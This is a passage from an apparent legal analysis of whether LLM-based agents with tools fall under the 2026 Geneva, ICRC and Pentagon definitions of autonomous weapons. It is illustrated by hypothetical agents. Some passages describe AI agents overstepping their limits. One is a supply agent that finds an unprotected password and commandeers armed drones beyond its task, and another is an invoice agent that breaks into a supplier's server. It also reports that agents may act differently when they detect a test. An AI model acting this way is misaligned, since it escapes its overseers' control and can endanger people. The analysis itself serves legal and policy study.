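In den Bosch told delegates that "operating together" meant the same as the old phrase about integration but avoided words that they understood differently. EJIL: Talk! doubts that the meaning is the same, because engineers have to design parts to be functionally integrated, while parts can operate together much more loosely. In a military network, one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Nobody could then list in advance which parts make up the weapon system. A general-purpose agent raises the same difficulty because it picks its tools as it works.

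The same article warns that the capability wording could cover every sensor that might feed into an attack. States might then have to conduct a legal review of each one under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war. This reading seems to stretch the sentence somewhat, because grammatically the combination must be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and a radar alone is not. But the text gives no test for deciding which radars belong to the combination, so the concern remains.

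Before the adoption, in den Bosch stated for the record in a formal session how the group understood the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the description "is framed in terms of capability" and does not depend on what a system was designed for or on its primary function. The group had considered proposals based on those criteria but had not adopted them. A general-purpose agent therefore cannot be excluded just because nobody built it as a weapon, although the combination must still include at least one weapon.

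The chair, in den Bosch, said that the words "is capable of" also apply to the manner of engagement. On this reading, a drone that can kill is a LAWS even if it is only used to destroy empty trucks, though the new phrase about loss of life, read by itself, might suggest that a drone becomes a LAWS only when it kills someone. A combination that could never kill anyone, directly or indirectly, would seem to fall outside the definition, which was not obvious from the December draft.

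Last, he clarified that a specific group of targets is one that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. If they give the system only a category or class, and it selects the objects to attack itself, the exclusion does not apply. This meets most of Pakistan's objection and brings the text close to the Pentagon's "specific target group", which also accepts a particular formation but not a type of tank. It does not address Brazil's objection. In den Bosch did not say how long a choice of target stays valid, so a formation that scatters before the drones arrive is as hard to classify under the Geneva text as under the Pentagon directive.

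The transcript comes from speech recognition software and is not an official record. But it matches the adopted text on the most important phrase, "is capable of", and its distinction between groups and classes fits what in den Bosch had said earlier in the week. The legal weight of the understandings is less certain. No delegation contested them when he invited comments, but they are the chair's explanation and not part of the paragraph, and paragraph 25 allows later changes, including the exclusion of certain types of system. A state that prefers a narrower definition could reopen these understandings in a treaty negotiation.

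### Definitions the group did not adopt

Several of the failed proposals would have treated general-purpose agents very differently. The most important would have defined the weapons by their design instead of their capability. Israel wanted to replace "can" with "is designed to", arguing that a weapon's design shows how its makers intend it to be used and that other texts under the convention use similar language. India also preferred "designed to" but did not insist on it. It distinguished this from the wording of the convention's protocol on incendiary weapons, "primarily designed to", which had led to disputes. China asked for a sentence stating that LAWS are designed to kill people and are capable of doing so.

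Switzerland replied that such wording would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose. Norway added that intent is difficult to prove, and that engineers design most weapons to produce a physical effect, such as an explosion, which soldiers may direct at people or things. Both objections seem right to me for purpose-built weapons, and they are stronger for commercial models.

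 The developer of such a model can truthfully state that it designed no weapon at all.

China proposed a still narrower definition in a 2018 position paper, which listed five features of a LAWS: it is lethal, no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of circumstances, and it learns from its surroundings until its abilities exceed what people expected. Any weapon with an off switch would fall outside this definition, and so would Agent B, because its commander can recall the drones. Agent B might also fail the learning requirement, since the network inside a commercial model usually stays fixed between updates, however freely the agent plans. In the debate on 31 August, China based its argument on design and lethality and did not mention the five features.

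Other states wanted to define LAWS by people's role. Italy's version covers a system that, "once activated", can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention, which is nearly the Pentagon's definition with "identify" added. Cuba argued that choosing a target at the planning stage does not guarantee control later, especially if the surroundings change. It wanted a system to qualify for the exclusion only if people also kept meaningful control and judgment over it throughout its life, from design to attack. An agent that improvises how it reaches an approved target could qualify for the adopted exclusion but not for Cuba's.

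### The duties in the text

The rest of the text sets out what states should do about the systems that paragraph 25 describes. It takes a two-tier approach, banning some systems and some uses outright and regulating the others. None of it is currently binding, but the strength of the wording varies, and delegates fought over the wording because a later treaty might copy it.

The strongest wording in the GGE on LAWS draft of December was "prohibited". It applied to three things:

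- using LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering by their nature or otherwise cannot comply with the law of war
- using LAWS if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as that law requires
- directing LAWS at civilians or civilian objects

These rules largely restate existing law. The rule on effects is the most relevant to agents, because the same agent can act differently from one run to the next.

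The draft used the weaker word "should" for the practical limits. States should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a system can carry out by itself. They should ensure that it cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in real time, and that people can deactivate it in good time or it can disable or destroy itself. The draft also advised states to keep LAWS within a defined perimeter and use them only against military objects.

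The draft based these measures on a more general requirement, that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is "needed" to comply with the law. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC thought that the law of war already implies this requirement, while the United States regarded judgment and control as useful guidance that the law does not strictly require.

Legal review seems to have changed from something states "should" do, as it was in December, to something they "must" do. Türkiye's delegate listed paragraph 37 of the adopted text, which covers legal review, among the paragraphs that use "must", along with 31, 32, 34, 41 and 42. Paragraph 36, which contains the rule on mission parameters, was not on the list, so the practical limits are probably still advice, though the delegate said the list was incomplete. The day before the adoption, In den Bosch had also adjusted the rule on mission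 parameters. He used "material" throughout the text because he found words such as "substantially" too ambiguous.

One organisation, INHR, which runs expert dialogues on military AI, raised agents directly. It told the group on 31 August that a system may stay nominally under human control while pursuing its goals in ways the commander neither intended nor authorised. It recommended clear mission boundaries, safeguards against drifting goals, and tests of agents as complete systems, since they may behave differently when they detect a test. The rule on mission parameters partly addresses this problem, but an agent could stay within every parameter and still choose a method nobody expected.

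Türkiye joined the consensus with a long list of reservations, which the UN transcript records in full. It reads every "must" as referring to duties that a state already has, and denies that these paragraphs reflect customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it will carry out legal reviews only in line with its own obligations. It reads the rule on mission parameters as permitting autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human has authorised beforehand, and it rejects any reading that requires constant, direct human control. It also does not accept that the text requires anyone to share source code or training data.

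### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group sent its report to the convention's Review Conference, recommending that the parties endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work would continue. At a preparatory meeting, in den Bosch presented both recommendations. Most of the disagreement was about the future work.

By August more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026). Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces this support to a joint statement by 42 countries in September 2025. That statement left the legal form of the instrument open, so not all of these states had committed to a treaty. Sri Lanka and Cuba explicitly asked for a legally binding instrument. Austria wanted a mandate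 to negotiate a protocol and warned that another round of discussion would not settle anything the group had failed to settle in its last week.

Supporters of a treaty were not especially happy with the text. Austria told the preparatory meeting that the outcome was well below its expectations because a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. In August, the ICRC (2026) had urged states not to weaken paragraph 25 or narrow its scope. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

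Russia and the United States opposed new legally binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions or prohibitions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep them under human control. It wanted the group to continue as a forum for discussion. Türkiye also objected to treating the text as a step towards a binding instrument.

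The conference ran from 16 to 21 November, a day longer than planned. States agreed to work on an instrument for two more years but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Paragraph 25 will therefore probably remain a working description until late 2028, unless supporters of a treaty take the subject elsewhere. Bruun and colleagues point out that these supporters could go to the General Assembly, which does not need consensus, or leave the UN entirely, as states did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

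## The Red Cross definition and the rules it proposes

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took part in the Geneva talks, but it is not a state and its definition is not binding. Governments still take notice of it because the ICRC has a "unique standing" with them as a humanitarian organisation, according to Defense One (2021). The ICRC's position on autonomous weapons, published on 12 May 2021, consists of a definition, two proposed bans, and limits on the weapons the bans would leave legal.

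### The definition, with a landmine as the example

The ICRC's 2021 position defines autonomous weapon systems as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". After a person activates or launches the system, it triggers a strike itself, in response to what its sensors pick up and based on a "generalized 'target profile'". Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, said such weapons "fire themselves when triggered by their environment, not by the user". The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time or place of the strike.

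An anti-vehicle mine has all of these elements. A soldier activates the mine by burying and arming it. Its sensor measures weight, and its target profile is anything heavier than a set weight. The profile is "generalised" because it describes a type of object rather than one vehicle, so a loaded school bus may match it as well as a tank does. The soldier knows where the explosion will happen, but not when it will happen or which vehicle will set it off. For a munition that flies around searching for radar signals, the place is uncertain too. If the soldier instead watched the road and detonated the same explosive with a switch, it would not be an autonomous weapon, because the soldier would have chosen the vehicle and the moment.

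The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026), a position paper that first appeared in October 2025, describes mines as "rudimentary autonomous weapons". The definition also covers some loitering munitions, the guns that defend ships against missiles, and the systems that shoot down rockets aimed at tanks. These weapons do not have to use AI, and their sensors may measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radio signals instead of weight.

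A weapon is not autonomous merely because it steers itself or locks on to a target that someone has already chosen. The paper also leaves out software that helps people make decisions, and an ICRC page on military AI lists autonomous weapons, decision support and cyber operations as separate uses. This matters for agents A and C, neither of which fires a munition itself.

### Why the ICRC wants two bans

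The ICRC argues that every strike by an autonomous weapon is an attack that began when a person activated the weapon. It reasons that the law of war requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that nobody makes this judgment before each strike once the weapon is running. The ICRC acknowledges that experts disagree, but points out that a treaty on mines already applies several rules on attacks from the moment a soldier lays a mine.

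A commander therefore has to assess every strike the weapon might carry out, across the whole area and for as long as it is active, including any changes the commander could reasonably foresee. This is manageable for a gun that fires only at incoming missiles over open water, but much harder for a weapon that moves through a town for two days.

One of the proposed bans would cover autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to "blind firing". Existing law prohibits weapons that soldiers cannot aim at a specific military target, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC thinks that many unpredictable weapons would break this rule, but it wants a treaty to ban such weapons explicitly because governments disagree about what the law implies.

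The other ban would cover autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC bases this proposal partly on ethics and partly on how quickly a person's legal status can change. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look, to a sensor, much like one about to raise it and shoot. Soldiers may not attack a civilian just for stealing weapons from a base, but if the civilian is helping the enemy, they may attack while that help lasts. No target profile could list all the signs that distinguish these cases. The ICRC adds that a large swarm unable to recognise surrender or injury could leave no survivors, which might violate the rule against denying quarter.

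Part of the ICRC's argument is weaker for an agent built on a language model, because the argument assumes a weapon that reduces a person to a few measurements. A model that can interpret images might recognise a white flag or a man crawling away from a wreck. But states disagree about whether a white flag means surrender or a request to talk. The ICRC's main legal claim, that people must make these judgments and remain accountable for them, does not depend on how well a machine interprets images.

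The strongest precedent for a ban on targeting people is the history of landmines. States first restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996. In 1997, most states decided that these restrictions were not enough and banned anti-personnel mines, though not anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC would prefer to act earlier this time, and cites the ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before any army had fielded them.

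### Limits on the remaining weapons

The ICRC wants to ban only some autonomous weapons. For those that are predictable and attack only objects, it proposes limits on targets, duration, area, scale and the situations in which forces may use them.

The limit on targets would confine these weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Many other objects are lawful targets only because of how someone uses them. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers to the front but not when it returns empty, and a weapon activated earlier in the day might not detect the change.

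Limits on time, area and the number of strikes would reduce how much a commander has to foresee. The ICRC would also confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects. Where feasible, users would have to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. Otherwise, the weapon would need a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

The ICRC argues that most of these limits match what armed forces already do. Most of today's autonomous weapons attack missiles, radars or ships in places without civilians, and a person supervises almost all of them. Mines are the main exception. The argument may weaken if armed forces keep widening the range of targets, which the ICRC says is already happening.

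Agent B would violate several of these limits even if neither ban applied to it. It operates in a fixed place and has an end time, but civilians may use the bridge, and the commander can recall the drones but need not watch what they see. Its instruction also does not restrict it to military vehicles. An army could add such restrictions, but each one would make the agent less general-purpose.

### What the ICRC has added since 2021

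The core of the ICRC's position has stayed the same, but some of the wording has become firmer. In 2021 the ICRC gave limiting targets to military objectives by nature, and limiting use to places without civilians, as examples of possible restrictions. The later position paper requires both. It also extends the ban on unpredictable weapons, which in 2021 concerned a weapon's effects, by requiring that users can understand, predict and explain how the weapon functions.

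In June 2026, the ICRC (2026) called on states to use the November Review Conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It made its most detailed comments on the Geneva text in August, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which the UN lists as WP.4. The ICRC supported the draft as a basis for a treaty and called the definition in paragraph 25 "workable and principled". It also wanted states to keep the rule against LAWS whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, the detailed measures on human control, and the requirements for realistic testing, traceability and explainability.

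The working paper named two serious gaps in the draft. The draft did not ban targeting people, and it had lost the December version's restriction to military objectives by nature. The ICRC proposed a paragraph to fill each gap. The one on people would prohibit LAWS designed or used so that they are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. This wording closely follows the ban on anti-personnel mines, and it suits a weapon with a sensor and a fixed trigger better than an agent that analyzes a scene and evaluates several responses.

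An ICRC official quoted by Al-Monitor (2026) called unpredictable and anti-personnel autonomous weapons "the most unacceptable" categories. On 25 August the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres renewed their joint appeal for binding rules. In 2023 they had asked states to finish negotiating by 2026, and they now said "the risks have intensified", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

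The ICRC made another public appeal on 18 November, during the Review Conference, calling on governments to act immediately to keep force under "meaningful human control" (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). On 24 November, Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no "weapon, technology or method of war" should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026). This principle is broader than the definition, because a technology or method need not be a weapon system. It could cover an agent that plans attacks for others to carry out, but it includes no test for deciding which systems violate it.

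### Machine learning, but no language models

The 2021 position, the position paper and the working paper do not mention language models or general-purpose systems. The working paper does not name any AI technique. The position paper discusses machine learning, and gives weapons that incorporate it as an example of weapons likely to have unpredictable effects.

One of the two concerns it raises is opacity, or the "black-box" problem, in which neither the lawyers who review a weapon nor the soldiers who use it can work out why it produces a given output. Language models have this problem too, because their developers cannot fully explain individual answers.

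The other concern is that a weapon may keep learning after activation and so begin to apply force in ways its user did not foresee. This applies less directly to a commercial model, which does not usually learn during use. But the results of an agent's early steps still affect its later ones, so its user faces much the same uncertainty.

The ICRC also says states must repeat the legal review if a weapon's functioning changes in a way that affects how it selects or engages targets. Replacing the model in agent B with a newer one would probably meet this condition.

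### Where the definition and the ban pull apart

The ban on unpredictable effects fits agent B well, because the commander cannot know whether the agent will respond to a truck by hovering a drone over the road or dropping a munition. Two runs with similar trucks may end differently, possibly for reasons nobody can explain.

An army could reply that the ban requires only *sufficient* predictability. If the drones cannot leave the area around the bridge and carry only small munitions, their worst effects have a known limit. That might satisfy the 2021 wording, but the position paper would be harder to satisfy because it also requires the user to understand how the weapon works. The commander also cannot tell from a limit on the size of the explosion whether the agent will mistake a farmer for a soldier.

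The definition fits agent B less well. According to the position paper, autonomous weapons rely on "pre-programmed, generalized target profiles". The mine's profile is a weight, but nobody has written a profile for agent B. It has only a goal, and it decides from the camera images who counts as the enemy and whether to attack. It might also write a profile for itself during the mission. An army's lawyers could argue that a system without a pre-programmed profile is not an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense. In that case, the ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons would not apply to it, however unpredictable it was.

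On the lawyers' reading, agent B would be exempt because it has no written target profile. This would be a strange result, since the ICRC expects users to understand a weapon's target profile, and the lack of a written one is therefore a strong reason to prohibit the agent.

*Target profiles* (2020), by the British weapons-law group Article 36, gives good reason to reject that reading. It defines a profile more broadly, as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. Under that definition, every system that finds and strikes targets independently has a profile. Agent B's would be whatever combination of images and instructions leads the model to release a munition, even though nobody can write it down. But Article 36 also wants profiles to help operators understand what a system can do, and a profile hidden inside a network cannot do that.

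The ICRC's own usage also points towards a broader reading. The summary of its position paper defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human involvement. It mentions target profiles only in the next sentence, which explains how strikes come about. The ICRC also endorsed paragraph 25 of the Geneva text, whose main sentence does not require a target profile. So the ICRC would probably regard agent B as an autonomous weapon. But a treaty that copied the longer definition, including the word "pre-programmed", would give states an argument for excluding agent B, so the wording of paragraph 25 is safer.

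Existing law still offers some protection, because it prohibits indiscriminate weapons whether or not they are autonomous. But the prohibition applies only to weapons, and states would have to agree that a particular agent broke it.

### A humanitarian definition and an administrative one

The ICRC's summary is almost identical to the Pentagon's definition, but the two serve different purposes. The ICRC put its 2021 definition under a heading about its "concerns". The definition identifies the humanitarian problem of someone using force without knowing exactly whom or what it will hit. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons so that officials know which need senior leaders' approval.

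This helps to explain why the ICRC and the Pentagon directive treat mines differently. A mine is the simplest example of the problem that concerns the ICRC, and decades of civilian casualties from mines are part of its case for new rules. The directive excludes mines, which makes sense for an approval process meant for newer kinds of autonomy. The ICRC can also use a broad definition because a weapon that falls under it is not automatically illegal. Both organisations count a ship's defensive gun as an autonomous weapon, yet the gun could be exempt from the Pentagon's senior review and could remain lawful under the ICRC's proposed limits.

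The difference in purpose also affects how people would use each definition to classify an unfamiliar system. Pentagon officials classifying agent B would look at its capabilities, its intended use and the directive's exemptions. Someone using the ICRC's definition would have more reason to start with the commander, who chose a bridge and a time but not the people or vehicles that the drones might attack. Both approaches would probably classify agent B as an autonomous weapon. Senior officials could then approve it under the directive, even for use against people, but the ICRC's proposed treaty would prohibit that use whoever approved it.

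## Whether a model with tools is a weapon

The three definitions apply to an agent only if it is a weapon or part of one. Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems, paragraph 25 of the Geneva text requires a system to include "one or more weapons", and the ICRC defines autonomous *weapon* systems. None of them explains what a weapon is. This omission hardly matters for a missile, but it can determine whether the definitions cover a commercial model that someone has connected to a drone.

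### Weapons, means and methods of warfare

Treaties have restricted weapons for more than a century without a general definition of "weapon". As Greenwood recounts in *The Law of Weaponry*, the Hague Regulations of 1907 limited armies' choice of "means of injuring the enemy" and forbade arms, projectiles or material "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering". Additional Protocol I of 1977 limits "methods or means of warfare", and its Article 36 requires states to check whether each new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be lawful to use.

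Demeyere and Ruys, in *Means and Methods of Warfare*, find no authoritative treaty definition of "means" or "methods" of warfare, but they find a consensus that "means" covers weapons and the systems that launch or deliver them. Both a bomb and the aircraft that drops it are therefore means of warfare. Methods are ways of fighting, such as starving civilians, which is prohibited whatever equipment an army uses.

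The ICRC's guide to legal reviews does not settle the question either, because it lists kinds of weapon, such as anti-personnel and anti-materiel, lethal and non-lethal, without giving a general definition (Dienelt, 2018, *The Shadowy Existence of the Weapons Review and Its Impact on Disarmament*). Some legal scholars look for an "offensive capability" when deciding whether something is a weapon.

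The gap probably exists partly because the drafters of most treaties did not need to fill it. A treaty on gas shells only has to define gas shells, and an open term such as "means" can cover inventions that nobody foresaw. Ukraine's delegate defended this approach in Geneva on 31 August, during the argument over the word "lethal". The delegate said that humanitarian law deliberately leaves even basic notions such as violence undefined, and that people have to apply them case by case and with common sense, according to a machine-made transcript of that afternoon's session (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

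By common sense, a model on a server is fairly clearly not a weapon. It turns text into more text, so it has no offensive capability of its own, and it does not launch or deliver anything. That changes when its output steers a drone and opens the clamp that holds a grenade, because the software then does the job of a missile's guidance unit, which is part of the missile.

An army that hands its strikes over to agents may also have adopted a new *method* of warfare, even if its drones and munitions are old. Article 36 could then require a review even though the agent is not a weapon. But a new method would not bring the agent under the three definitions, which all require a weapon. Lawyers are still working out where Article 36 applies to AI. Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026) examines what states must review, and *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025)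 looks to earlier reviews of cyber weapons for criteria.

### How closely the parts must fit together

Of the three definitions, only the Geneva text directly addresses separate parts that together form one weapon system. An early draft called this an "integrated combination". According to a United Nations transcript, one delegate worried that the phrase would exclude systems whose parts cooperate without being physically joined, and supported an ICRC alternative, "a system including one or more weapons". The chair's team later added the word "functionally", as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records. By June 2026 the draft referred to "functionally integrated technological components", quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), so "integrated" now described the components rather than the whole combination.

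By 31 August, France, Mexico, Brazil and Pakistan, like Russia, wanted to cover systems whose parts may be in different places.

States agreed less about how the parts must be linked. The United States disliked "functionally integrated" and proposed components "whose integrated functions enable the system to" identify, select and engage a target. According to the United Nations transcript of the morning session, its delegate said this would make clear that the system, rather than its individual components, performs these tasks. The United Arab Emirates thought the old phrase was more precise because it showed that the components were working as parts of a weapon. Bangladesh feared that the chair's replacement, "operate together", would create uncertainty about networks in which different parts do different jobs.

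These differences could matter for agent B, which commands six armed quadcopters. Without the model, a soldier could still fly the drones and release their munitions by hand. On the strict reading of "functionally integrated", which counts only the parts a weapon needs, an army's lawyers could argue that the model is as dispensable as a weather station. That argument would fail under the American wording, because nothing else in the system selects targets. It would probably also fail under the adopted phrase, "operating together".

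It is safer to decide whether a part belongs to the weapon system by looking at what it does during an attack than by checking whether the rest could still find and attack targets by itself without that part. The second method fails when one part can replace another. If agent B has a backup model that takes over when the main one fails, removing either model alone changes nothing, so neither would count as part of the system.

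The same approach helps with shared models. One copy of a commercial model can serve many customers at once, so the copy directing agent B's drones may also be checking a furniture importer's invoices. The component of the weapon system is the running process that receives the drones' camera images and returns commands, along with its instructions and permissions, and it clearly does not include the invoice work.

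### Permanent, temporary and improvised connections

Agent B has a permanent link to its drones. The combination begins when a builder connects the munition-release tool to the model, even if the drones are still in their boxes, and ends when someone removes that tool. Short interruptions should not matter. Just as a rifle without cartridges is still a weapon, agent B is still part of one when its drones have dropped all their grenades or an enemy is jamming the radio.

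A permission that lasts for one session is harder to classify. Suppose a headquarters assistant, which normally drafts reports, receives a password that lets it command the same six drones until 6 a.m. The combination exists only while the password is valid, and during that time the assistant is in the same position as agent B.

In another arrangement, the link to the drones is permanent, but the agent has to ask before each strike except on nights when the commander gives it standing approval. The parts make up a weapon system every night. Whether that system is autonomous on the nights when the agent has to ask depends on how one reads paragraph 25. According to the chair's recorded understanding, the classification depends on what a system is capable of, and a system that needs only a changed setting to attack by itself arguably already has that capability. But the exclusion for human-chosen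 targets depends on what people do. The draft that delegates discussed on 31 August excludes a system "when" the people carrying out an attack determine the specific target. A commander who approves each target would meet that condition, but one who gives standing approval would not, so the classification could change from one night to the next.

Czechia's delegate similarly argued that the tasks people and machines perform "in a particular operational context" should be considered as well as a system's architecture. The drawback is that states have to review a weapon when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it, long before anyone knows which setting a commander will choose. A reviewer would therefore have to assume the most autonomous setting available.

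The hardest case is a tool that the agent finds or writes during its task. An agent might manage supplies at an army camp and have a command line on the camp's network. When a quartermaster asks why a convoy is late, the agent finds the server that controls the camp's armed drones, reads the password in an unprotected file, and writes a short program to send a drone to look at the road. If the password also lets the agent release munitions, the result is a combination of weapons and components that could find and kill people without an operator's intervention. Paragraph 25 does not require anyone to have intended this. An autonomous weapon system could exist for only as long as the program runs, and no state would have reviewed it, because nobody had decided to acquire a weapon.

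No agent seems to have taken over an armed drone, but agents have broken into live systems during tests. If releasing munitions required a separate key that the supply agent lacked, the agent could fly the drones but not engage a target, so it would fall outside the definition. If the agent wrote malicious code instead of taking over a drone, the question would be whether the code itself is a weapon.

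The adopted wording gives good grounds for denying that the supply agent was an autonomous weapon system all along merely because it could have written the program on any day. If that were enough, every competent agent with a command line near a military network would be one. At the end of the session on 31 August, in den Bosch thought the group was close to agreeing on components "that can operate together", which might have included parts that nobody had yet connected. The adopted version instead refers to components "operating together" and requires that combination to be "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target. The parts must therefore already work together, although they need not have attacked anything.

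This distinction was probably not deliberate. The United Kingdom had suggested a similar word order because the chair's phrase, "operate together to", clashed with the rule on non-lethal use. Ireland was concerned that the same phrase might seem to refer to the purpose of a system's design.

### Design, capability and use compared

A test based on what a system was designed to do exempts nearly every general-purpose model, and older law had the same weakness. A Hague declaration of 1899 banned projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. A shell that spread both gas and shrapnel had two purposes, so it arguably escaped the ban. At Ypres in 1915, German troops released chlorine from cylinders, which were not projectiles.

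China proposed a less strict version on the afternoon of 31 August, under which a LAWS would have to be "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It gave the example of equipment that marks or lights up battlefield targets. Such equipment might hit and kill someone in extreme circumstances, but China thought it would be wrong to regulate it as a highly lethal weapon. In den Bosch replied that armies often use weapons for purposes other than the original one, and mentioned the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved extremely effective against tanks.

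China's worry about flares and markers is reasonable, but the chair's reply is more relevant to agents, because a sentence of instructions can change their purpose. A design test works better when applied to the assembled system. Whoever gave agent B a munition-release tool designed a weapon, even though the developer of its model did not. The word "primarily" would weaken even this test, because an army could describe agent B as a system that keeps a bridge closed, mainly by hovering over the road.

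A capability test would be too broad if it did not require a combination that includes a weapon. It would cover any model that can interpret an image and write a command, because someone could connect such a model to a drone. The warning about sensors in EJIL: Talk! describes a milder version of this problem, which several states were trying to prevent. India wanted an extra word to show that the components must be linked to the weapons, and Australia understood that the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that only provide information. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, also reads an earlier draft as excluding such systems.

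The chair's understandings rule out the defence that nobody built the system as a weapon. But the Geneva wording requires a combination with a weapon, so it seems to leave out a bare model and an agent that has only office tools. The American remark about systems and components supports this inference, but it was not about language models.

Paragraph 25 does not define the "weapon" that the combination must include. Suppose a commander tells an agent that controls a fleet of ordinary delivery lorries to stop an enemy patrol. The system can kill people by running them over. An army could argue that a lorry is not a weapon because its manufacturer designed it to carry parcels. The definition would then depend on design again. The opposing argument is that a lorry becomes a weapon when someone uses it as one. The group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, according to JURIST's *UN arms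 conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). It could settle this by stating whether "weapon" includes ordinary objects that a system can use to cause harm.

A use test would include the lorries only once the commander gave the order. That avoids burdening harmless products, but it comes too late for any duty that applies before an attack, such as testing or approval. Pakistan made a related argument about lethality: if the definition depended on the outcome of an attack, nobody could tell whether a system was a LAWS until it had fired. A use test could classify a system before it fired, but only after someone had decided to use it.

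It also misses the supply agent, because nobody decided to employ that agent as a weapon. The ICRC (2026) combined two of the tests in its proposed ban on weapons "designed or used" to target people. This wording covers both machines built for that purpose and ordinary machines that soldiers have turned against people. But nobody designed or used the supply agent to target anyone, so it might meet neither test.

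The table shows whether each test would treat the same model as part of a weapon system.

| Arrangement | Design test | Capability test that requires a weapon | Use test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | No | No | No |
| Permanent link to armed drones | Yes, if applied to the assembled system | Yes, from assembly | Yes, once a commander employs it |
| Headquarters assistant with access for one night | Probably not, since it was built to draft reports | Yes, until the access ends | Yes, if someone employs it that night |
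| Supply agent that takes over armed drones | No | Yes, once it can release munitions | Probably not, since nobody chose to employ it as a weapon |

The law still applies to an agent that falls outside all three tests. France's delegate stressed that humanitarian law still governs the use of systems that paragraph 25 leaves out. An army that killed civilians with delivery lorries would be breaking that law even if the lorries fell outside the definition of a LAWS, and would escape only the extra duties that apply to autonomous weapons.

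### The comparison with chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 had to deal with a similar problem, because many poisons have ordinary uses. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, the gas that killed soldiers at Ypres. Article II of the convention therefore counts toxic chemicals, and the ingredients for making them, as chemical weapons unless their holder intends them for permitted purposes and their types and quantities fit those purposes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack.

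Inspectors can check the types and quantities of chemicals instead of relying only on what the owner says they are for. A few tonnes of chlorine at a waterworks would fit the stated purpose of treating water, but a few hundred tonnes at a barracks with no water plant would not. The convention also limits each state to one tonne of sarin and other chemicals that have almost no peaceful use.

The convention also differs from paragraph 25 in covering its items "together or separately", so a drum of nerve agent is a chemical weapon even without a shell to put it in. An equivalent rule for AI would close the gap for bare models by treating a model as a weapon before anyone connected it to a drone, unless its holder had a permitted purpose. But the check on quantity would not work. A chemical attack uses up chlorine, and the attacker has to make, store and move every tonne. Copying a model costs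 almost nothing, and one copy can run many agents at once, so an army that holds a single copy for accounting already has the software it needs to direct a thousand drones.

The check on type does little better, because the accounts department and the drone unit can use the same model file. A model trained further on pictures of tanks would be more suspicious, but agent B does not need one. Without the two checks, the rule depends on the holder's stated intention, and Norway considered intention too difficult to prove.

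Biological weapons are a closer match in one respect, since germs copy themselves too. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses much the same test of types and quantities, although a laboratory can grow a large stock from one vial. But a copy of a commercial model, unlike an anthrax culture, is almost no evidence of what its owner might be doing.

There is also no agreed list of permitted purposes for autonomous weapons. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that humanitarian law now bans chemical weapons completely, including their production, stockpiling and sale. The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore knew which uses they were trying to prevent. The Geneva text would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, so an army could state openly that it intends a model to select targets and still be within the rules.

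The convention's provisions on hardware carry over best. Article II also covers munitions and devices "specifically designed" to cause harm through toxic chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use directly with those munitions and devices. For an agent, the closest equivalents are the munition-release tool and the mechanism it operates, which have few uses outside an attack. Types and quantities are informative again here because inspectors can count armed drones. A furniture importer has an obvious reason to run a language model, but no obvious reason to own two hundred armed drones.

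## Cyber agents

Agents A and D have no munitions. Agent A's task is to disable an enemy army's supply network, while agent D breaks into a supplier's server while checking invoices. Neither fits easily into definitions written with drones and missiles in mind, although agent A could do more harm than many of the drones those definitions cover.

### Why the definitions leave out cyber operations

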